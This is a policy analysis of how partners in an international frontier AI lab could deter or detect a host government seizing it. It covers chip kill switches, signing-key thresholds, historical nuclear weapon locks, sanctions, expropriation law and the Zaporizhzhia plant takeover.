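Any government that can stop the lab can also threaten to do so unless its demands are met. Deciding who controls the switch therefore partly determines which members could blackmail the others.

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposes giving the leaders of all the founding members access to the kill switches. MacAskill doesn't say whether one leader could act alone. If one could, any of the five governments in the worked example could stop the whole lab, perhaps after an election brought an opponent of the project to power. If all five had to agree, the host could veto any use of the switches against itself, so they would be useless in a seizure.

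MacAskill credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder version, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and may destroy only its own. In the worked example, each founder would own 200,000 chips. A founder attempting blackmail could then threaten only a fifth of the lab's chips, and would have to destroy its own property to carry out the threat.

But if all the chips are in one country, this rule gives weak protection against the host. If all four partners destroy their chips after a seizure, the host still has its own 200,000. If the members are middle powers with the outside compute assumed earlier, the host has 216,000 H100-equivalents in total and the partners have 63,000. If the value of sole control falls in proportion to the number of working chips the host gets from the lab, seizing is worth −2. If it depends on the host's share of all remaining compute, which is 77%, seizing is worth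 136 and the host should go ahead.

Finnveden's rule could also fail to hinder an American seizure. "Intelsat for AGI" proposes that the United States pay for 52% of the project and host half of the compute. If members owned chips in proportion to their investment and kept them at home, the United States would own every chip on its soil, and the partners would have none there to destroy. They would have to insist on owning some of the chips in the United States, with some American chips placed abroad in exchange.

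Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) briefly suggests a mechanism by which any n out of m parties could remotely disable critical AI hardware under agreed conditions, but it doesn't give values for n and m. With five members, three would be a natural choice. Stopping the lab this way would then take at least three governments, and the host's four partners could still disable the hardware if one of them refused.

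A lower threshold makes it harder for a group of friendly governments to protect a member that has broken the rules. One proposal for shared deterrence, published in 2026, would let about 30% of the members switch off the compute, which means two members out of five or three out of nine. Its author would also consider a higher figure. The treaty would have to count members rather than votes, because with Forethought's voting shares, a 30% threshold would let the United States stop the lab alone, while the other eight founders, with 15% between them, never could.

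If the lab uses licenses, the treaty has to set how many members must sign each one to keep the lab running. To let any two of the five members stop the lab by refusing, the treaty must require four signatures. The members can divide the signing key in much the same way as the key to the weights.

The table uses the earlier assumption that a host has a 10% chance of extorting what it needs from each partner. It is also based on licenses lasting a week and each member's server having a 1% chance of being down for the whole of any given week.

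| Who can stop the lab | Signatures needed to run it | Chance that the host can keep it running | Accidental stoppages |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Any one member | 5 | 0.01% | 2 or 3 a year |
| Any two members | 4 | 0.4% | One in 20 years |
| Any three members | 3 | 5% | One in about 2,000 years |

The last column is too optimistic, because one flaw in the members' shared software could disable every server in the same week. Even so, letting any one member stop the lab looks like a bad idea. It gives every government the power to blackmail the rest, causes frequent stoppages, and adds little protection beyond that of a two-member rule.

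Letting any two of the five members order a temporary stop seems about right. A pause does little harm and is reversible, so it makes sense for a small group to be able to order one quickly. For the same reasons, threatening a pause is more believable than threatening to destroy $30 billion worth of chips, so the treaty should require the lab to restart after a fixed period unless a third member agrees to extend the pause. Two members could still make the pause permanent by destroying their shares of the signing key. The lab could prevent this by keeping spare shares in a neutral vault that releases them only with three members' consent. Destroying the chips should take at least three members because it is irreversible.

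### Nuclear weapons on foreign soil

Governments have dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s, when the United States began stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries. The host countries had soldiers around the bases, and the United States wanted to be sure that these countries couldn't use the weapons on their own.

From 1959 to 1963, Britain had about 60 American-built Thor missiles that could reach the Soviet Union. Britain owned and manned them, according to Hansard (1983), the record of debates in Parliament, while a small American force had custody of the warheads. A launch required a British officer's key to start it and an American officer's key to arm the warhead, so either country could prevent one.

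The arrangement lasted through the Cuban missile crisis, when the Thors were on alert, but no attempted seizure ever tested it. Britain had little reason to try, since it had its own nuclear weapons and depended on the American alliance. Britain's key came with ownership of the missiles. When American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in the 1980s, the United States owned them, and Britain had only a promise of a joint decision on their use. Finnveden's rule likewise ties control of a chip to paying for it.

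A weapon that needs two officers' keys is protected only until one officer takes the other's key by force. The Americans began to worry that this would happen in other NATO countries. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, show that they wanted locks that would prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" as well as a launch by someone who was mentally ill. President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO forces in Europe until there were plans to install the locks. In a talk, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin said the locks guarded against terrorists, enemy countries, rogue American troops and allies, and that allies were the original motivation (Bellovin 2004).

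In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces, including those held by American troops (The White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). A memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, accompanied the order. The main device was an electromechanical lock that kept a weapon from working until someone entered the right code. The program would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

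Wiesner wrote in his memo that the locks would probably be decisive against a single deranged person, and would deter allied or American troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis. But they could not guarantee that a weapon would be useless to a foreign power that had seized it. That would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to get around the lock, which he said needed more research. Later American locks reportedly disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. A chip that merely stops working when its license expires is closer to the locks of 1962. It delays a host that has seized it, but remains intact for the host's engineers to study.

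The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 came closer to a real test. The United States kept a few dozen nuclear bombs at Incirlik, an air base run by the Turkish air force. During the coup attempt, the Turkish authorities cut the base's electricity, and afterwards they arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of involvement. According to NTI, a nuclear security organization, the US Air Force has custody of the weapons at such bases in Europe, while the host guards the perimeter and controls access to the site. In a dispute between the two countries, the perimeter guards would therefore be on the host's side.

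Rofer (2016), in *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?*, judged that the bombs were in little danger. She had worked at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory for 35 years, and pointed out that thieves would have to get past several fences and armed guards to reach the underground vaults. If they got a bomb out, they might defeat its lock within "weeks or months", but they would be pursued the whole time. She was writing about thieves and coup plotters, and said she couldn't fully assess a takeover by the Turkish government. A government in control of the country could work on the lock for that long without being pursued on its own soil.

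Ukraine had more time to get past the locks on nuclear weapons than any thief would. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, making its arsenal the third-largest in the world. Ukraine had physical control of them, but Moscow kept the codes and the command system. Ukraine's engineers were unusually well qualified to get around these controls, since one of its factories had built Soviet intercontinental missiles. Estimates of how long Kyiv would have needed to gain full control vary, but 12 to 18 months is common. In 1994 it agreed to give up the weapons in return for security assurances and economic help, and the last warheads left in 1996.

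Nobody knows whether the estimate was right, because Ukraine never made a full attempt. The locks were only one of Ukraine's reasons for agreeing. It was short of money, would have struggled to maintain the warheads, and faced pressure from both Washington and Moscow. But the locks kept Ukraine from having a usable arsenal while the three governments negotiated.

These cases suggest that a lock can delay someone who has physical custody but can't keep a determined state out forever. A joint lab might get less time than Russia did. A host with a million chips could ruin thousands in experiments and still have nearly all of them, and AI may make its engineers faster. But the lab might also need less time, because a model locked for a year would be out of date if someone else had built a better one, whereas a nuclear weapon keeps its military value for decades.

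That is difficult if the partners have lost all their chips too. In the worked example, the four middle-power partners would have only 63,000 chips outside the lab and would need more than five years to repeat a four-month training run. If half the lab were on their own territory, they could repeat the run in about seven months. Locks are therefore much more useful to a lab that has also split its data centers, because the partners can use the time the locks give them.

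### Accidents, hackers and an American refusal

The most practical objection is that the lock might stop the lab by mistake, for example because a satellite link fails or a certificate expires. If a training run costs $6.6 billion, as Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2028, and lasts four months, each lost day costs about $55 million.

Petrie proposes making licenses last for several days and preparing other ways to deliver them, such as satellites or a courier with a storage device. The chips could also slow down before stopping completely, which would give engineers a chance to notice the problem. These measures make accidental shutdowns less likely, but longer licenses also give a host that seizes the lab more time to use it. The partners could use short licenses in the weeks after a training run ends, when a seizure would be most tempting, and longer ones at other times.

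People who fear an accidental lockout may also weaken the lock. According to the nuclear expert Bruce Blair, the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command worried that launch codes would not arrive in time in a war, so it kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has said that nobody ever used such a code to enable a missile, which doesn't quite contradict him. Engineers at a joint lab could be tempted to keep spare licenses for similar reasons, so inspectors from several members should check that they haven't.

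Nvidia argues that a kill switch in a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that had a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia says the backdoor's existence damaged users' trust. The company also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent.

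The comparison only partly fits a joint lab. The Clipper chip gave outsiders a way to read secrets, whereas a license lets them decide only whether the chip runs. The members would also have agreed to the lock in a treaty. Hackers who stole one member's share of the signing key couldn't issue licenses, because the chips would need signatures from several members. Nvidia is right, though, that any switch gives an enemy something to attack. With a two-member rule, disabling two members' servers for longer than a license lasts would stop the whole lab. The members would need spare servers in several places, and should limit the lock to the joint lab's chips so that a mistake couldn't affect hospitals or air traffic control.

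The hardest objection to answer is that the leading state may refuse. MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" foreign kill switches on its territory, and offers Finnveden's rule as a more acceptable alternative. Other states have been just as suspicious of American switches. When the United States considered helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons with code locks, Pakistan worried that the technology would contain a secret kill switch. China raised the same suspicion about the H20 chip.

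The partners could offer the United States the same power over their own sites. The United States could then disable a European or Asian site if the host tried to leave with its part of the lab or lost control of the data center to a foreign army. The partners could also ask for a lock on only the chips they had paid for. American officials would find it harder to call this an attack on their sovereignty, since the partners could otherwise keep those chips at home.

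The United States might also agree because the lock would weaken it less than its partners hope. By the October 2025 figures, if half of the lab were on American soil and the United States seized it, the country would have 2.7 times as much compute as its partners. If locks disabled every chip in that half, it would still have 1.9 times as much, because they would not affect the chips it already had. It could run a readable copy of the weights on those chips the same day, so kill switches do little against the United States unless the partners also keep the weights encrypted.

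## Making seizure costly after the fact

Where locks and divided keys can't stop a host, the partners have to rely on the penalties it expects afterwards, which are the term C in the decision rule. C is 50 in the worked example. Past hosts were mostly penalized late or not at all, so a planner needs to know how soon and how much each penalty would hurt.

### Giving the host something to lose

Economists use the word "hostage" for anything of value that a party will lose if it breaks its word. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, takes an example from Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper wants to free her prisoner but is afraid that he will go to the police. He can confess a serious crime to her, or commit one in front of her if he has none to confess. She can then let him go, because she could expose his crime if he talked.

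In Raub's simplest model, one side gets T by cheating and R by keeping its word, and a hostage worth K to that side will keep it honest if K > T − R. In the worked example, cheating is worth 240 and staying is worth 100, so the hostage must be worth more than 140, which is also the decision rule's threshold for penalties. This assumes that the host is certain to lose the hostage if it cheats. If the host saw only an even chance that its partners would agree to take the hostage, the hostage would have to be worth more than 280.

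Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) associates such commitments with specialized investments that are hard to reverse, and describes them as reciprocal acts to safeguard a relationship. A joint lab with a single site lacks this reciprocity, because the host holds the partners' chips while they hold nothing of the host's. The partners could correct this by keeping some of the host's chips on their territory, or by having the host deposit money abroad as a bond.

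Letting the partners keep the bond after a seizure would compensate them for part of their loss, but it would also give them a reason to accuse the host falsely. A neutral bank could hold the money and pay it out only if an independent panel found against the host. The Bank for International Settlements might be suitable, since its charter has no exception for Swiss security. The partners must also be willing to carry out the penalty. Keeping a deposit costs them nothing, whereas a trade embargo would hurt their own companies, so the host might doubt they would keep it up.

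### How the bargain changes as the chips age

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign investors lose their bargaining power. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a company starts with more bargaining power because it can build somewhere else. Once it has dug a mine, it can't take the mine away. Local firms gradually learn the business, and the government demands more, first through higher taxes and eventually through full expropriation. *AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide for investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, makes a similar point about AI, that a government has more leverage over a finished data center than it had while competing to attract one.

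The theory fits factories less well than mines. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. The investor's position weakened very slowly, and sometimes improved, where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries. AI chips are an extreme case of changing technology. Unlike copper in the ground, which will be just as good in ten years, today's chips will probably be a poor way to train a frontier model in five. A host that wants to stay at the frontier therefore needs a supplier for the next generation of chips.

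How much this restrains the host depends on when it expects to benefit. Suppose the host would get the 300 from sole control as 60 a year for five years if it could replace its chips. If a supply cutoff reduces the second year's benefit to a half, the third year's to a quarter, and so on, the host gets only about 116 in total. Seizing is then worth 43, and the host stays in the project. But if 240 of the 300 comes in the first year, the same cutoff leaves the host with about 254. Seizing is then worth 153, and the cutoff doesn't deter the host.

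The partners could also deliver the chips in yearly batches. A host that seized the site after the first of five batches would get 200,000 chips and lose the prospect of 800,000 newer ones. But the lab would have to train smaller models in the meantime, which is a serious drawback if it has competitors.

### How soon each penalty would hurt

The times in the table are rough estimates for a host that has seized a working data center.

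| Penalty | When the host first feels it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing its money abroad | Within days | It can freeze the partners' money too |
| Taking its data centers abroad | Within days | Its companies may disable them first |
| Withdrawing foreign staff | At once in research, later in operations | Technicians can keep a finished model running |
| Stopping chip deliveries | When it next needs to expand | Installed chips keep working |
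| Stopping lithography service | After some months | Other chip buyers suffer as well |
| Treaty arbitration | After years | It usually brings only money |
| Political-risk insurance | Perhaps never | The insurer pays, not the host |

A freeze is quick because each government only has to instruct its own banks, as the European Union did with Russia's reserves in 2022. It would be dangerous against the United States, since Washington could cut the partners' banks off from the dollar. The many American data centers abroad may be a better target. Quinn Emanuel's guide mentions a $15 billion AI site that Google has promised to build in India. Taking over such sites would give the partners compute as well as punish the United States, unless the owners had already locked the machines.

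Withdrawing staff hurts the next model more than the current one. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), a plan for a frontier lab run by middle powers, allows for about 3,000 technical staff and 150 senior researchers. Leicht also expects AI agents to outnumber human workers at frontier labs by 2027, and a host that had seized a good model could use such agents to do some of the departed staff's work. The partners could at least make it easy for people to leave, for example by covering their pay. Paying all 150 senior researchers for a year would cost $0.75–1.2 billion at his estimate of $5–8 million each, which is little compared with the price of the chips.

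Foreign investors usually seek a remedy through arbitration. More than 2,600 investment treaties and similar agreements are in force, and most let a company bring a claim against the host before an international tribunal. Quinn Emanuel's guide warns that tribunals usually award compensation rather than order the host to reverse what it did, and that a treaty's security exception may protect the host. Treaties also differ in which investors they cover, so a joint lab would have to check each shareholder and contract before building.

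Arbitration would be nearly useless against an American seizure. Of the eight other founding countries proposed in "Intelsat for AGI", only South Korea has an agreement that lets its investors bring arbitration claims against the United States. That agreement requires tribunals to accept either government's claim that its essential security was at stake. An award against a smaller host could be more useful, because the partners could collect it from the host's property abroad. But it would still come too late to have much influence on a government in a crisis.

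Insurance mainly helps the partners rebuild. It could weaken deterrence a little, because partners who expect a payment have less reason to start an expensive fight. At the price AerCap was quoted for its aircraft, insuring $30 billion worth of chips would cost about $270 million a year. Private insurers probably wouldn't take on that much risk at one site, since the aircraft owners had to go to court over $4.5 billion. A policy from a body such as the World Bank's insurance arm might deter a host that needed the bank's loans, but few countries rich enough to host a frontier lab need them.

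### The exporter's hold over chips abroad

The United States recently showed how much control a chip exporter can claim over data centers in other countries. On November 19, 2026, it began to restrict the computing power that those data centers sell to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, said the aim was to stop restricted countries from getting around its rules by renting chips elsewhere. The bureau had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). (BIS here is the bureau, not the bank in Basel.)

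According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in American export rules. That is about 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of the lab in the worked example.

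The requirement also applies if the data center finds such customers later, even if the chips have since passed to someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The American government may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

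If a middle power seized a joint lab, the United States could write a similar rule against data centers that served that country's government. But it could also write one against a joint lab it disliked. If China joined a project that used American chips in a neutral country, the lab might need US permission to serve Chinese companies.

The threat is mostly to future supplies. In guidance from May 2026, the same bureau did not require genuine data center operators to stop using and servicing chips they already had. A host that has just taken a million chips might put up with getting no more for a year.

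### Whether middle powers could withstand American pressure

Leicht wrote his essay in June 2026, just after the United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. He argues that a middle-power project must be able to withstand American coercion even to get started. By his rough estimate, it would cost $500 billion over four years and need about three million advanced Nvidia chips. The United States could refuse to sell the chips, threaten the members' trade or security, or offer one member cheap data centers and better access in return for leaving.

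His answer is a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia depends on all of these, so he expects it to lobby for the project. The demand would be modest, since the United States would only have to keep selling chips to a project it probably didn't take seriously. Even so, he calls the shield a highly risky bet, because it uses up leverage the members might need for something else.

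In a lab led by the United States, the allies would have to use the same leverage to recover what Washington had seized. That is a much larger demand, and the United States would have more reason to endure the shortage. A cutoff of lithography service would also be hard to limit to one country. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies use, so the allies would have to stop servicing machines in Taiwan, which had done nothing wrong, and would run short of chips themselves. The machines would not all stop at once, and chips already in production would keep arriving for months. China's ban on exports from Nexperia's factories worked faster because carmakers had few chips in stock.

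Leicht also proposes that members forfeit their investment if they leave early. Suppose five countries each contribute $100 billion to his project, and $300 billion of that goes into data centers. A member that seized a fifth of the data centers would keep $60 billion worth and lose its $100 billion stake. If it hosted and seized half, it would keep $150 billion worth and come out ahead. Forfeiture therefore deters seizure only if no member hosts data centers worth much more than its stake, and even then only if the AI model seized with them adds little to their value.

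### Shareholders with a reason to object

People inside the host country can also make a seizure costly, and Bostrom's "open global investment" model depends on this. One or more listed companies would develop AGI, and investors everywhere could buy shares, including sovereign wealth funds and the governments of rival countries. He suggests a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. Shareholders' voting power need not match their share of the profits. In his illustration, there are three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and the company could reserve the classes with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

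Bostrom expects wealthy and well-connected shareholders in the host country to oppose a seizure because they would lose money. He compares this to multinationals that bring in prominent local business families as co-investors when they build in countries with weak courts. These shareholders also have a reason to stop a government from breaking property law for one company, since the same law protects everything else they own. He thinks this protection may be sturdier than an institution that governments create specially for AGI.

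The host government would promise at the outset, and periodically repeat, not to nationalize the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell. Ideally it would put these pledges into laws and treaties. The company could hold its model weights through foreign subsidiaries and spread its data centers over several countries as far as security allowed, so that much of what it owned would be beyond the host's reach. If the host broke its promises, other governments could as a last resort seize the assets on their own soil or use the shared shutdown switch.

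Some evidence from Chile suggests that local allies help a company get compensated after a seizure. Eden and colleagues recount a study of two American copper companies that Chile nationalized in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got nothing. This is only one pair of companies, and Kennecott still lost its mine. Compensation would not be enough for partners who needed the model.

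The model's main weakness is that shareholders and foreign partners can want different things. Bostrom would let the host regulate the company, vet its staff and stop it from selling dangerous products. If the US government ordered the company to reserve its best AI model for American agencies and paid full price, American shareholders might do very well. Defense contractors work under tight government control, and their investors rarely complain. Wide shareholding therefore protects property better than it protects foreign partners' access to the AI, which is mainly what a written order to the operator would threaten.

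Bostrom acknowledges that an AGI company may be easier to nationalize than a defense contractor, because it could make enormous profits with few employees and be blamed for unemployment. A joint lab could still borrow part of his idea by reserving shares for pension funds in the host country. These could come from the 23% that "Intelsat for AGI" proposes selling to other states and companies. If the lab's contracts stopped dividends whenever a founder lost access to the model, an order excluding foreigners would cost the pension funds their dividends.

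### If the first superhuman AI settles everything

All these penalties work only if the host is still vulnerable when they arrive. If the first AI to surpass people at nearly everything gives its owner a decisive lead, a host that seized it could use it to design its own chips, get around sanctions and overpower its former partners. Raub uses the term "golden opportunity" for a chance to cheat that is too attractive for future sanctions to deter, and seizing such an AI could be the largest one any government has had.

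In that case, the penalties would fall only on a host whose seizure had failed. Seizing would pay if

(V × p) − (1 − p) × C > S

With the values in the worked example, the penalties would have to exceed 700 to deter the host, instead of 140. If the next model were worth 900, the penalties would have to exceed 3,100, or 31 times the value of membership. A bond or embargo is unlikely to cost a rich country that much.

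The objection is weaker if the host isn't sure whether the model is decisive. Suppose it puts the chance at one in ten, and values sole control at 3,000 if the model is decisive and 300 if it isn't. If the host escapes the penalties only when the model is decisive and works, the penalties would have to exceed about 387 to deter it. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, about 163 would be enough. Doubt helps the partners a lot, but the first test results may remove it.

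Another reply is that a superhuman AI might make everyone rich. Bostrom points out that someone who would be content with ten solar systems has little reason to fight for a thousand galaxies. In the decision rule, staying in would then become more valuable along with sole control. If the model were worth 900 to the host alone and membership were worth more than 720, the host would stay even without penalties. But Bostrom adds that many people care about being ahead of others, and that such wealth may not seem realistic enough beforehand to calm anyone. Governments also worry about military security, which depends on relative strength, so this reply may persuade military leaders less easily than shareholders.

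The most important disagreement is over how long the host would remain vulnerable to retaliation. A superhuman AI might still need new factories, power plants and weapons before it could protect its owner, and building these could take years. Those who doubt this can point to Forethought's scenario of a sudden jump in efficiency. If that happened, the chips the host had already seized might give it a decisive lead before a supply cutoff had much effect.

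| Time until control is decisive | Partners have the same model and similar compute | Host has the only usable model |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | The partners' ability to compete deters more than penalties do | The objection is right, and later penalties hardly matter |
| Years | Moderate penalties can deter | A long cutoff of chips and lithography can deter |

An American seizure of half of the project proposed in "Intelsat for AGI" would fall between the two columns, because the partners might have the model but would have far less compute. A lab of middle powers with evenly split sites would be closer to the left-hand column. Nobody knows how long a decisive lead would take to develop, but the partners can avoid leaving the host with the only usable model. They should have encrypted copies they can open without the host before anyone tests what a new model can do.

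## Recognizing a seizure and responding in time

Encrypted copies, kill switches and penalties are useful only if the partners notice a seizure soon enough to use them. A host that wants a working lab has a good reason to hide the seizure, because its partners may keep sending licenses, key shares and engineers while they are unsure whether it has happened.

### Early warning signs

Most of the early signs could also have an innocent cause.

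| What the partners notice | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stops answering some questions | Legal advice or privacy law | Ask whether it has received orders it can't disclose |
| Foreign engineers' passes stop working | A security scare | See whether the host's own engineers are locked out too |
| New guards arrive | The old contract ended, or there is a real threat | Find out who gives them orders |
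| Inspectors can't enter a hall | Repairs or an accident | Ask for an escorted visit within a day |
| The chips do more work than the lab's log shows | Hardware tests | Compare the log with the power meter |

Secret orders are the hardest to detect, because the host can make it a crime for the operator to mention them. The partners could have the operator sign a weekly statement that it has received no such order and treat a missing statement as a warning, but a host might force the operator to keep signing.

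### Creeping expropriation

International law has long dealt with governments that take property without admitting it. Zhu notes in the *Harvard International Law Journal* that most expropriation now happens through laws and regulation rather than by decree or military occupation. UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a guide from the UN's trade and development body, defines creeping expropriation as a gradual encroachment on an investor's rights that eventually destroys nearly all of the investment's value or deprives the investor of control. Each step may look minor, so tribunals consider the series as a whole.

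A tribunal first asks how much value the owner has lost, and a partial loss is rarely enough to count as a seizure. When a mining company claimed that American rules had ruined a gold project it valued at $49.1 million, the tribunal found that the project was still worth more than $20 million and rejected the claim.

Losing control of an investment can count as expropriation even if the property keeps its value. One tribunal's examples of interference with control included a government running the company day to day, detaining its staff or supervising their work, taking its sales income, blocking dividends and interfering in the choice of directors. In another case, Ghana expelled the man who was financing and managing a resort project, and the tribunal treated his expulsion as the last step in a creeping expropriation.

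The loss must normally be permanent as well. A Canadian export ban that temporarily held up an American waste company's business did not qualify as a seizure. But after Iran's 1979 revolution, a tribunal ruled in several cases that "temporary" government managers had taken American companies' property, because the owners had no realistic prospect of getting it back.

Even a severe loss may not count as expropriation if it results from a fair, non-discriminatory rule made in the public interest, such as a safety law. A host that reserved 30% of a joint lab's computing time for national safety research would have a fairly good defense, since the partners would still have most of the compute and the host could call the measure temporary regulation. The partners' case would be stronger if the host had promised in writing not to do this. Under a 2008 trade agreement between China and New Zealand,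 for example, a finding of expropriation is more likely when a state breaks a binding written commitment to the investor.

These tests decide whether a state owes compensation, so a tribunal can wait until the owner has lost almost everything. The partners need to act before then, so their treaty should define a seizure by signs that people on the site can see or count, such as closed rooms, missing staff and unexplained computing.

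### The takeover of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine shows how a takeover can proceed while the original staff stay at work. Russia's invading army seized the plant, rather than the host government, so the takeover began suddenly. But what Russia did afterwards is close to what a host might do to a joint lab.

Russian forces took control of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on March 4, 2022. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022), the Ukrainian staff kept running the reactors, but under a Russian commander. By March 13 at least 11 people from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, were on the site. In late April Ukraine reported that Russian specialists were demanding daily reports on "confidential issues", including security and the handling of nuclear fuel. The Russian military also guarded the site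 and controlled access to it, although under Ukrainian law the plant's managers were still responsible for both. It also occupied the emergency center, so the staff had to set up another.

IAEA monitors arrived in September, six months after the takeover, and the agency has kept a team there since. Until then, it had depended largely on what Ukraine told it. The agency wanted "direct, fast and reliable information", Nuclear Engineering International reported. The monitors saw the shell damage, found military trucks in two turbine halls, and recorded which areas the staff could no longer enter freely.

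The IAEA has also helped to keep the plant safe. ENSREG and WENRA, two groups of European nuclear regulators, credit the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, with helping to negotiate ceasefires so that crews could repair the plant's power lines (*ENSREG WENRA Statement on Ukraine* (2026)). In late November 2026 the plant had to rely on its diesel generators for the 28th time in the war, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). A ninth local ceasefire began about a week later (APA's *IAEA* (2026)).

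The monitors' presence did not stop Russia from taking over the plant. A new Russian operating company was registered on October 3, 2022, according to Interfax's *Putin instructs govt to establish Federal State Unitary Enterprise Zaporozhye NPP*. President Vladimir Putin then signed a decree making the plant federal property, and the Russian nuclear operator said it would transfer all employees to the new company (DW's *Putin decrees takeover of Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*). *Russia Claims to Federalize Ukrainian Nuclear Plant* (Davenport, 2022) reports that the Russians also abducted and temporarily held the plant's Ukrainian director, and pressed the staff to sign contracts with Rosatom. All this happened within about six weeks of the monitors' arrival.

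Russia temporarily recognized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's Ukrainian licenses while it prepared its own, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*. It licensed the first reactor in December 2025 and the second in February 2026, and the plant's Russian management said this consolidated its "legal status as a Russian nuclear power facility" (Interfax, 2026). All six reactors are shut down, so Russia gets no electricity from them, but Ukraine has lost 5.7 gigawatts of capacity.

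The monitors still don't have full access to the plant. In the summer of 2025 they regularly visited the reactor halls and all six main control rooms, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025). But the plant kept them out of the western ends of the turbine halls, one of the electrical switchyards, and a central warehouse they had been unable to visit since July 2024. Security personnel sometimes stopped them from talking openly with staff. Plans to connect the plant to the Russian grid were either confidential or, the plant said, unknown to it.

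The IAEA experts at the Zaporizhzhia plant also avoid saying who is to blame for attacks. Grossi said in November 2026 that his agency has a technical mandate and must be able to independently verify anything it says (Mulko (2026), in *Гросси объяснил отказ МАГАТЭ обвинять ВСУ в ударах по Запорожской АЭС*). This caution probably helps the experts stay, since they depend on Russia for access. The state broadcaster reported that Russian troops and police provided security when the 37th team took over that month (Karpenko (2026), in *На ЗАЭС прошла очередная ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ*).

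### What foreign staff could see in a data center

A joint lab should have its foreign staff in place from the first day, because a host that has just seized the site may not let anyone in for months. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has usually had about four monitors at a time, and the lab would need many more. If each of the four partners supplied two engineers for each of three daily shifts, the lab would have 24 people a day, enough to watch the control room and walk through the halls.

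They could see who gives the guards orders, whose passes work, who has administrator accounts and whether anyone is adding storage devices or network cables. They could also compare the lab's job log with its power meter readings. If the host secretly ran 100,000 chips that the log listed as under repair, the site would use as much as 140 megawatts more than the logged jobs would need.

The chip locks would provide another check, because partners abroad could compare the number of licenses the site requests with the work in the log. This would reveal work left out of the log, but not a secret project logged as an ordinary job. Engineers might notice such a project, but only if they knew what the job was supposed to produce.

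Some kinds of seizure would be almost impossible to detect. An unencrypted one-terabyte copy of the weights could be sent over a five-gigabit-per-second link in about 27 minutes, or someone could carry it out on a drive in their pocket. If users encrypt their questions to the model, the staff can't tell what the host is asking it.

The treaty should give foreign staff the right to enter every room, talk to local colleagues in private and report directly to their own governments. It should also treat a refused visit as a warning sign, so that staff don't have to prove what is in the room. Unlike the IAEA's monitors, they should be free to say whether they think a seizure has begun. Each needs a secret word that means "I am being forced to say this", because the host could detain them or make them report that all is well.

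### When to act on a warning

Partners who act too late lose the model, and those who act on a false alarm may destroy their own lab and start the crisis they feared. They should act when

x × A > (1 − x) × F

They should act when x is greater than F / (F + A), where x is the chance that the seizure is real, A is the loss they avoid by acting if it is, and F is the loss from acting if it isn't.

In the worked example, suppose membership is worth 100 to the host and to each of the four partners, and a host with sole control of the model would do the partners another 200 of harm in total. Destroying the chips during a real seizure would prevent only the 200 of harm, because the partners would still lose the lab. If the alarm was false, they would lose membership worth 400 and suffer perhaps another 100 of harm from the host's anger. Destruction is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of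 a real seizure is above 500 / 700, or 71%.

A temporary pause has a much lower threshold. Suppose the lock on the chips has a 70% chance of holding, so that refusing new licenses avoids 140 of the 200. Suppose also that a false alarm does 10 of harm on the same scale, mostly in bad feeling, since three lost days of a training run would cost only about $165 million. The partners should then pause the lab if they think the chance of a seizure is above 10 / 150, or about 7%.

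Once the pause is in place, destruction is harder to justify. It would prevent only another 60 in losses in a real seizure and cause another 490 in a false alarm, so the threshold for it rises to an 89% probability that the seizure is real. If the host's engineers made progress on the lock and its chance of holding fell to 20%, the threshold would drop to 75%.

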